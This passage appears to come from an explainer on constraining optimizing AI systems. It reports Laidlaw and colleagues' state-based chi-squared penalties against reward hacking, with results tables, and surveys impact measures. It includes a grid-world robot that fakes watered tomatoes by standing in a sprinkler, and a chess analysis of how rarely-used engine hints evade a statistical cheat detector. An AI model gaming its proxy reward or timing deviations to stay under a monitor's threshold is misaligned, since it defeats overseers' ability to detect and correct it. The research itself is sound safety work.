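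Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties on the average divergence of actions can't give such a guarantee. Their counterexample has a good state and a bad state that the system can't leave. In one version, the reference moves from the good state to the bad one with a probability of 1% per step, and each step counts 1% less than the one before. The reference then spends half of its weighted time in the good state. If a system raises the probability to 2%, its actions in the good state diverge by only 0.006 bits per step, but its share of weighted time there falls to a third. In slower and slower versions of this process, the divergence per step approaches zero while the effect remains as large.

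A budget for the whole run would add up these small divergences. Wentworth's limit implies that the states at any moment can't diverge by more than that sum. The sum can also include many differences in action that never affect the state, so measuring the states directly makes the penalty track the harm more closely.

To estimate the divergence, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the system's states and actions from the reference's. Its output approximates the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. They tested the method in three simulators and a small grid world, where a robot that should water tomatoes can stand in a sprinkler and make them all appear watered. They also tested chi-squared penalties on a chatbot, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with each penalty at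 its best strength.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
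| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Without a penalty, every system did much worse than the reference. The usual KL penalty on actions prevented the collapse but brought almost no improvement in the pandemic and glucose simulators. The penalty on states and actions achieved most of the possible gain for glucose but only a small part for the pandemic. These results are for the best penalty strength, which someone who doesn't know the true reward can't select directly. But penalties on visited states tended to work over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions.

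For a chatbot that answers one prompt with one reply, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, so the improvement in the last row comes only from replacing KL with chi-squared. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ for systems that hold long conversations or use tools.

### Measuring effects directly

Another approach is to measure the effects themselves instead of bits. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed avoiding side effects among five practical research problems. Researchers have since proposed several impact measures, which designers subtract from an agent's reward.

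| Proposal | What it penalizes |
|---|---|
| Low-impact AI | Differences between the world with the AI switched on and the world with it off, over many measured features |
| Relative reachability | Loss of the ability to reach states that would have been reachable if the agent had done nothing |
| Attainable utility preservation | Changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing |

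Unlike a count of bits, these measures can distinguish the switch from the password. Destroying the world makes almost every other state unreachable and almost every other goal unattainable, while the hospital has the same options whichever random password it uses.

The main difficulty is deciding which differences count. If the measure includes the position of every air molecule, butterfly effects make every plan's effects look enormous, but if it includes only a short list of features, it can miss the harm. The designers also need a model that predicts the effects of each action, and an overseer may not have a good one when the system is more capable than the overseer. A ratio cap requires a safe reference but does not require such a model.

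### A few hints in a chess game

Chess provides measurements of how much a small intervention can achieve. Chess programs, called engines, are far stronger than any person, so players can cheat by consulting one. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) reports that Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules.

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan and colleagues developed a way to judge chess moves against a model of human play. The model accounts for the player's strength and the difficulty of each position, so finding an obvious move is weak evidence of cheating even if an engine would also have chosen it. Here the model is the reference generator, and a player who keeps finding moves that are improbable at their rating comes under suspicion.

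Keren measured how much a cheat can gain from only a few hints. Two copies of the engine Stockfish played each other at a rating of 1500, roughly the level of someone who is no longer a beginner. A full-strength copy, better than the world champion, could choose a limited number of White's moves. A win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Keren compared three ways to time the hints:

- At random.
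- When the strong engine's move would raise White's expected score by more than a set threshold. With one hint available, the best threshold was about 0.2.
- When the gain was at least about as large as White could expect from saving the hint for later.

| Hints allowed per game | Random timing | Threshold | Looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.84 | Not tested |
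| 4 | 0.57 | 0.91 | Not tested |

White scored about 0.51 without hints, so one hint at a random moment made no measurable difference, while one at the right moment added about 0.2 points per game. Five random hints helped less than one well-timed hint. Each figure is an average over a million games, so chance can't explain these gaps. Because people are worse than engines at winning from a good position, Keren estimates that a human player would average about 0.63 with one well-timed hint.

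If a player would have found the suggested move one time in ten, the hint adds only 3.3 bits to the log-likelihood ratio of the whole game. To see how long a player could cheat this way before being caught, suppose that the player normally finds the engine's preferred move half the time and that each game has 30 moves worth scoring. An honest player would match the engine about 15 times per game, with a standard deviation of 2.7. Suppose also that the organizers act only when a player's matches are five standard deviations above expectation, which would happen to an honest player about once in 3.5 million tries.

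Someone who copies the engine on every move crosses that threshold in a single game. Suppose instead that a player takes one hint per game and would have found the suggested move unaided one time in ten. The hints add 0.9 matches with the engine's moves per game, so the player would take about 230 games to reach the threshold. A test that gave more weight to difficult moves would need fewer games. By Keren's estimate for human players, the hints would earn the cheat about 28 extra points over those 230 games.
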